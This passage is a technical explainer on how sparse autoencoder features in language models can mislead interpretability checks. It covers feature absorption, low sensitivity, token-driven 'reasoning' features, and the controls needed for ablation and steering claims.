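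In a check that leaves out one word at a time, the "short" feature would fail, even though it is part of a general mechanism. The main S feature would pass, but an explanation that includes only this feature would be wrong about "short".

This happens because the autoencoder's training penalises the total strength of active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activations for the word "short" are their sum. Using a separate feature for each direction takes two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along the sum needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the activations equally well. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the main S feature does not activate on "short".

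Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader concept stopped responding whenever the narrower concept was present. Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more often in those with more features or fewer features active at once. Their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases where one feature has a much larger effect than all the others and the main feature doesn't activate at all.

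*HiPACE* (2026), a paper from September, calculates when an autoencoder should use separate features for related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, and when it should use one feature for the whole family. The switch comes at a penalty of

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

where k is the number of specific concepts present and α is the size of what distinguishes each of them from the family. One way to reach this formula is to compare costs. Separate features cost λ each, or λk in total. A single family feature costs λ once but leaves an error of α² for each concept, or λ + α²k in total. The two totals are equal at the value above. With three concepts present, separate features are cheaper below 1.5α² and the family feature is cheaper above it. *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for the case where the family feature replaces the specific ones, which is the reverse of what happened with "short".

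The formula describes an idealised case, but it shows that the choice of penalty in the autoencoder's training can make a feature look specific without any difference in the model itself. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to training that penalises each sample separately, and proposes adding a term that rewards consistency across samples. It reports substantially less of both problems without worse reconstruction.

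### Low sensitivity

A feature may also respond to only some of the texts that express its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to those that activate it. They count absorption as one cause of low sensitivity. To measure a feature's sensitivity, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, had a language model write ten more like them, and calculated the share of the new texts that activated the feature.

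They applied this to an autoencoder with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor imitations do not seem to explain the low sensitivity. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79 percent of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of texts that had activated the feature.

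A feature with low sensitivity can easily activate on only one of the prompts relevant to it. If eight prompts are relevant and each independently has a 0.2 probability of activating the feature, there is a 34 percent chance that exactly one does. The leave-one-out check would correctly show that the evidence comes from one prompt, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the feature represents something unique to that prompt.

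Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active too rarely or that no longer responded when the text was shortened, which removed 79 percent of the features in the largest autoencoders. Their averages are therefore little evidence about rare features, which include many of those most likely to fail a leave-one-out check. The sensitivity estimate for each feature is also rough, because it is based on only ten texts. A feature that responds to five of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

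### Telling a specialised feature from a spurious one

A specialised feature affects the behaviour for one item and continues to do so on new prompts with that item. A spurious feature is associated with the behaviour on that item but does not affect it, or its apparent effect disappears on new prompts. Removing the item removes all the evidence for either kind of feature, so a leave-one-out check cannot distinguish them. The Mary feature is specialised, since ablating it lowered the margin even in a new sentence structure. The keys feature looks spurious as an explanation of failure, because ablating it did not reduce the failures.

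The easiest response to a failed check is to narrow the claim. A researcher who claimed that a feature identifies recipients can claim instead that it raises the model's preference for "Mary" when Mary is the recipient. The prompts about Mary then become the items to leave out one at a time. This needs no new model runs if the individual effects are available and there are enough prompts about Mary. However, the explanation then covers only one name in 16.

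New prompts that contain the item can show whether even the narrow claim holds, but someone has to write them and rerun the ablation. Measuring activity alone would take less work, but it would have missed the loss of Sid's effect. The new prompts should also vary the sentence structure, since changing only the places and objects would have made that effect look more reliable than it is. Natural examples for rare features may be hard to find. A language model can write some, as one did for Tian and colleagues, but people then need to check them, as they do with paraphrases.

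If splitting or absorption seems likely, the researcher can test a family of related features together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this for features that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating the selected features together lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. The drops ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points and were larger than those from ablating random sets of similarly active features. Such a test needs those random sets as a control, and the researcher has to define the family before seeing the results. A joint effect does not show that every feature in the family contributes, since one could be responsible for all of it. To find out, the researcher has to repeat the ablation, leaving a different feature in place each time.

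When each feature serves a different item, the researcher can instead pair each item with its own feature and average the effects. Ablating each of Munigety's ten features on its own name's prompts gives a mean drop of 0.65. Leaving out Jane, the name with the largest drop, lowers the mean only to 0.59. The result for the group is therefore robust, although each feature would fail the check on its own.

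Even this result applies only to names that the autoencoder saw in training. When Munigety tried eight new names, the model still answered correctly, but none of the ten features was the strongest for any of them. Three other features were strongest instead, one of them for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The one-to-one match between names and features may therefore come from training an autoencoder with 1,024 features on only 16 names, rather than from how GPT-2 small represents names in general.

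## Features that pass because they are active on almost every prompt

A leave-one-out check can also pass a feature that is unrelated to the behaviour if the feature responds to a word, format or position that all the prompts share. Suppose eight prompts that ask a model to reason all contain the phrase "step by step". Feature G responds to that phrase, so it has an effect of 0.10 on each prompt.

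A ceiling on how often a feature may be active, like the one in the multiple-choice audit, would reject G here. But if the researcher added eight ordinary prompts without the phrase for comparison, G would be active on only half the prompts and would pass.

### Candidates for reasoning features

Researchers often look for the features behind a model's reasoning by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026), George Ma and colleagues asked whether features chosen this way represent reasoning or only the words that accompany it.

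They took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general web text, each 64 tokens long. For each feature, they recorded its highest activation in every passage and calculated Cohen's d between the two groups. They kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. They did this for seven combinations of model and layer, using DeepSeek-R1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 3, and for two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. The average d in each of the 14 resulting lists was between 0.675 and 1.043, so the candidates separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

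Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust such candidates. They model the activations for a reasoning passage as

h = a·v + b·g

In this model, v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g represents the reasoning. It is a random mixture of many other directions because people can phrase the same argument and divide it into steps in many ways. The autoencoder's penalty λ lowers every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero.

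Suppose a and b are both 1, the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The reasoning directions have a typical strength of 0.1, so about 95 percent of them fall below 0.2 and disappear. The autoencoder keeps 64 percent of the cue's squared strength and about 1 percent of the reasoning's. This result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, which is part of what Ma and colleagues set out to discover. They present the result only as motivation for their experiments.

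### Inserting the tokens

The first experiment tested whether a few tokens could activate a candidate feature without any reasoning. Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate most strongly, inserted some of them into ordinary passages, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting three at the start or replacing random words, and classified each candidate by its largest response. The shares below are calculated from their counts for the 14 lists.

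| Classification | Increase in strength (Cohen's d) | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | 26% |

Taking the largest of eight responses makes a positive result slightly more likely. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that doesn't respond to the tokens has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching 0.2 standard deviations in any of the eight. The weak category is more questionable. If the tokens raise a feature's strength by 0.2 standard deviations and reasoning text raises it by 0.9, the tokens don't explain most of the difference. Only the 56 percent of candidates in the first two categories clearly follow tokens or short phrases.

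Means over many features can also exaggerate how much the tokens explain. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, on the mathematics dataset, the mean strength was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 after inserting the tokens and 558.3 on reasoning text. Insertion closed 94 percent of the gap in means, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. But the medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so insertion closed only 36 percent of the gap in medians. A minority of very high values probably dominates the means.

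The share of candidates with at least a weak response ranged from 45 to 90 percent across the 14 lists. Ma and colleagues give this as the range for all 22 configurations they tested. But the share was 43 percent in two of the other eight, both from Gemma 2 models, and 95 and 96 percent in two more that ranked the features differently.

### Searching for counterexamples

A candidate that ignores inserted tokens may still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues therefore used Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the 364 context-dependent candidates. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, then wrote ordinary passages with that pattern and paraphrases of reasoning passages without it. An ordinary passage counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum strength on reasoning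 text. A paraphrase counted if it activated the feature at less than 5 percent of that maximum. The search ended after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round.

Gemini classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. The counterexamples were usually easy to find. In the 153 cases for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, three quarters took one or two rounds, so at least three in ten attempts of each kind succeeded. Across these and the other eight configurations, none of the 374 tests identified a genuine reasoning feature.

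Many of the published counterexamples are convincing. One feature on a list from Gemma 3 4B responded to sentences that state a purpose and then a necessary first step. It was strongly active on directions for tourists walking to a ruined temple. Another responded to phrases such as "I need to" and "I should". It was barely active when Gemini rewrote a division problem without the first person but kept the calculation.

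Other counterexamples are weaker because Gemini changed whether the passage contains reasoning. In one original, a writer thinks through which areas of AI to discuss, but the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly. A real reasoning feature should become less active when a paraphrase removes the deliberation. In another passage, which was meant to contain no reasoning, someone works out whether their car tyres need air, which many people would call practical reasoning. Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so human judges should check at least a sample of both.

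Ma and colleagues got the same result without Cohen's d when they repeated the procedure with two other rankings for one model, layer and dataset. One ranked features by AUC, and the other by how much more often they were active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. These left five and four context-dependent candidates, respectively, and Gemini rejected them all. The two new lists have the same average d and the same average AUC to three decimal places, so they probably contain nearly the same features and provide much less evidence than three independent rankings would.

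Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers choose by comparing activity on two kinds of text. They do not claim that the models lack internal representations of reasoning. They say that a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that the relevant information could be spread over many features.

### Why leave-one-out would pass these candidates

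An imaginary feature that detects the word "first" might be active on 400 of the 1,000 reasoning passages and 50 of the 1,000 ordinary ones. Its d would be 0.92, and removing any one passage would lower this by less than 0.002, leaving it far above 0.3, the minimum that Ma and colleagues required of a candidate.

Removing every passage with the word "first" would expose this detector, just as removing the keys prompts exposed feature 17,491. This check would not work for a feature that responds to a whole style of writing, such as a first-person plan in numbered steps. If nearly every reasoning passage has that style, removing those passages leaves almost nothing to analyse.

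Leaving out a dataset is more effective, since two datasets may have different styles. In the six Gemma 3 combinations, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features on the mathematics dataset were also in the top 100 on general questions. That is more than the roughly 0.6 expected by chance, but most candidates still depend on which dataset the researcher uses. The features on both lists were not genuine either. Gemini again classified the shared context-dependent ones as detectors of things like mathematical notation and formal phrasing.

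### The case for reasoning features

No researcher appears to have published a direct reply to Ma and colleagues, but earlier work offers evidence on the other side. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report 46 features in DeepSeek-R1 8B that they associate with uncertainty, exploration and reflection. They started from ten words that the model uses far more in its reasoning than in finished solutions, and scored each feature by its share of total activity near those words minus its share elsewhere. They read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and chose the 46 from these.

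To guard against features that depend on a single word, they multiplied the first term of their score by H^0.7, where H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. H is 1 for an even spread and 0 for a feature that is active near only one word, which therefore cannot get a positive score. A feature spread evenly over five words keeps about 78 percent of the first term. This has much the same effect as leaving out one word at a time, and the same limitation, because a feature that responds to a hesitant style common to all ten words still gets a high score.

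The steering results are the main evidence that these features do more than detect words. Amplifying one of them raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3 to 66.7 percent. Amplifying others raised scores from 93.2 to 95.4 percent on another mathematics test and from 50 to 54 percent on a set of science questions. The model also wrote up to 20.5 percent more text.

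These gains are smaller than they look. The AIME gain is four problems out of 30, and it is the best result among seven features. Galichin and colleagues had also tried all 46 features on the second mathematics test to find the most promising, so the later gain on that test includes some selection bias. In that first trial, nine features improved accuracy by at least half a point, while eight lowered it by up to four points.

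Ma and colleagues argue that such gains could come from a cue alone. Amplifying a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then check its work because checking usually follows that word. On this account, the feature affects the output but does not represent reflection. Galichin and colleagues also report that their features are absent from models without reasoning training. This does not rule out the cue explanation, because training on text full of "wait" and "perhaps" could also create features for those words.

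Ma and colleagues' steering experiment is not strong evidence against reasoning features. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy on the same science questions fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so two of the interventions probably damaged the model's answers in general.

The two groups chose features differently from the same autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1 8B. Ma and colleagues classified 136 of their 200 candidates from this autoencoder as at least weakly token-driven. They tested 40 of the others, and Gemini rejected all of them. They do not say how many of Galichin and colleagues' 46 features were among the 200. Running the insertion and paraphrase tests on those 46 would be the most direct way to resolve the disagreement.

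*Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) cites the critique and proposes autoencoders that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. These autoencoders' features would need the same tests, since a chunk can also have a recognisable style.

### Features shared by almost every question

A researcher can also identify the features that are active on almost every item and measure how much of a result remains without them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, a study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, or whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. They had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They recorded which features were active at the answer position both times, ablated these shared features in the direct run, and measured Δp, the fall in the probability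 of the model's answer.

A large Δp might come from features that are active on any multiple-choice question. Wang and colleagues therefore counted how many questions had each feature in their shared set, and called a feature ubiquitous if the share exceeded 90 percent. They then removed the ubiquitous features from the set to be ablated and calculated

retention = mean Δp without the ubiquitous features / mean Δp with all shared features

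A retention of 1 means that leaving the ubiquitous features intact does not change the measured effect. The tests covered 15 combinations of dataset and model, each with 9 to 24 ubiquitous features.

| Model | ARC-Easy | LogiQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
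| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Wang and colleagues report that 87 percent of the effect remains on average, but the 15 published values average 82 percent and range from 30 to 100 percent. Without the two Qwen models, the average is 70 percent, so the overall figure obscures a large difference between models. For Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA, most of the effect disappears.

High retention also does not show that the ubiquitous features are unimportant. For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Easy, ablating all the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.88. Ablating only the ubiquitous ones lowered it by 0.83, and ablating only the rest lowered it by 0.61. These two drops add up to 1.44, far more than 0.88, because a probability cannot fall below zero, so once ablating one group has removed most of it, ablating the other can remove little more. Measuring the change in logits would avoid this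 limit.

Retention after removing the ubiquitous features should also be compared with retention after removing the same number of shared features at random. Llama 3.1 8B has only about 13 shared features per question on average, so its 9 or 10 ubiquitous ones are probably most of the set, and a random removal of that size might also lower Δp a lot. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison. Not every ubiquitous feature is an artifact, since answering any question may require some of the same processing.

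Wang and colleagues also looked for features that merely encode the answer's letter. They gave each model the letters A, B, C and D on their own and recorded the active features. This time they ablated all the features active in the direct run except those. Average retention was 0.997, and the lowest value was 0.981. This is good evidence that features for *reading* a letter do not drive the result. But at the answer position the model is about to *write* a letter, and the features that make it write "B" may not be active when it reads "B".

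### Controls for a shared confound

Leave-one-out only tests whether a result depends on particular items in the set. Testing whether a feature means what its label says, or whether the whole set shares something other than the behaviour, requires prompts or features from outside the original comparison.

One control is a matched prompt that keeps the original's format, length and typical phrases but lacks the behaviour. The researcher subtracts the feature's effect on the matched prompt from its effect on the original and averages the differences. Feature G has an effect of 0.10 on a prompt that asks for reasoning "step by step" and 0.10 on a recipe that gives instructions "step by step", so its average difference is zero. A leave-one-out check on the differences, which removes one pair at a time, then tests for both the shared confound and dependence on one prompt. The difficulty is knowing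 what to match, and Gemini's guesses in Ma and colleagues' study are one way to find out.

Counterfactual edits change only one property of a prompt. Inserting a cue such as "wait" into ordinary text tests whether the cue alone can activate a feature. Paraphrasing a reasoning passage to remove the cue tests whether the feature needs it, just as the paraphrased personality sentences tested whether specific wording was needed. Keeping the cue but breaking the reasoning, for example by replacing the steps with unrelated statements, would test whether the feature needs the reasoning.

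For a claim about ablation or steering, the control is a set of equally active random features. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used this control to study how Llama 3.3 70B corrects itself when steered off topic. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Ablating random features that were active about as often and as strongly raised it to 4.2 percent. The effect therefore does not seem to come from ablating active features in general, although the experiment used only three random sets. If the 26 features were no different from random ones, they would have a one in four chance of producing the lowest rate of the four sets.

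The random features must also come from a large enough pool. Wang and colleagues compared the shared features with an equal number of features that were active only in the direct run. But on LogiQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an average of 13.4 shared features and only 4.2 direct-only features, so there were usually too few to match. On average, the pool was smaller than the shared set for all five models on that dataset. These controls may therefore have had near-zero effects partly because fewer features were ablated.

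Features that are active equally often can still respond to different things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) paired features from two groups by how often they were active, which reduced the difference in frequency from 0.715 to 0.080 standard deviations. It notes that the groups could still differ in syntactic, positional or semantic content. A feature for "wait" could easily affect self-correction more than a random feature that is active just as often. To show that a feature represents self-correction, a researcher would have to compare it with features that respond to "wait" whether or not the model is correcting itself.
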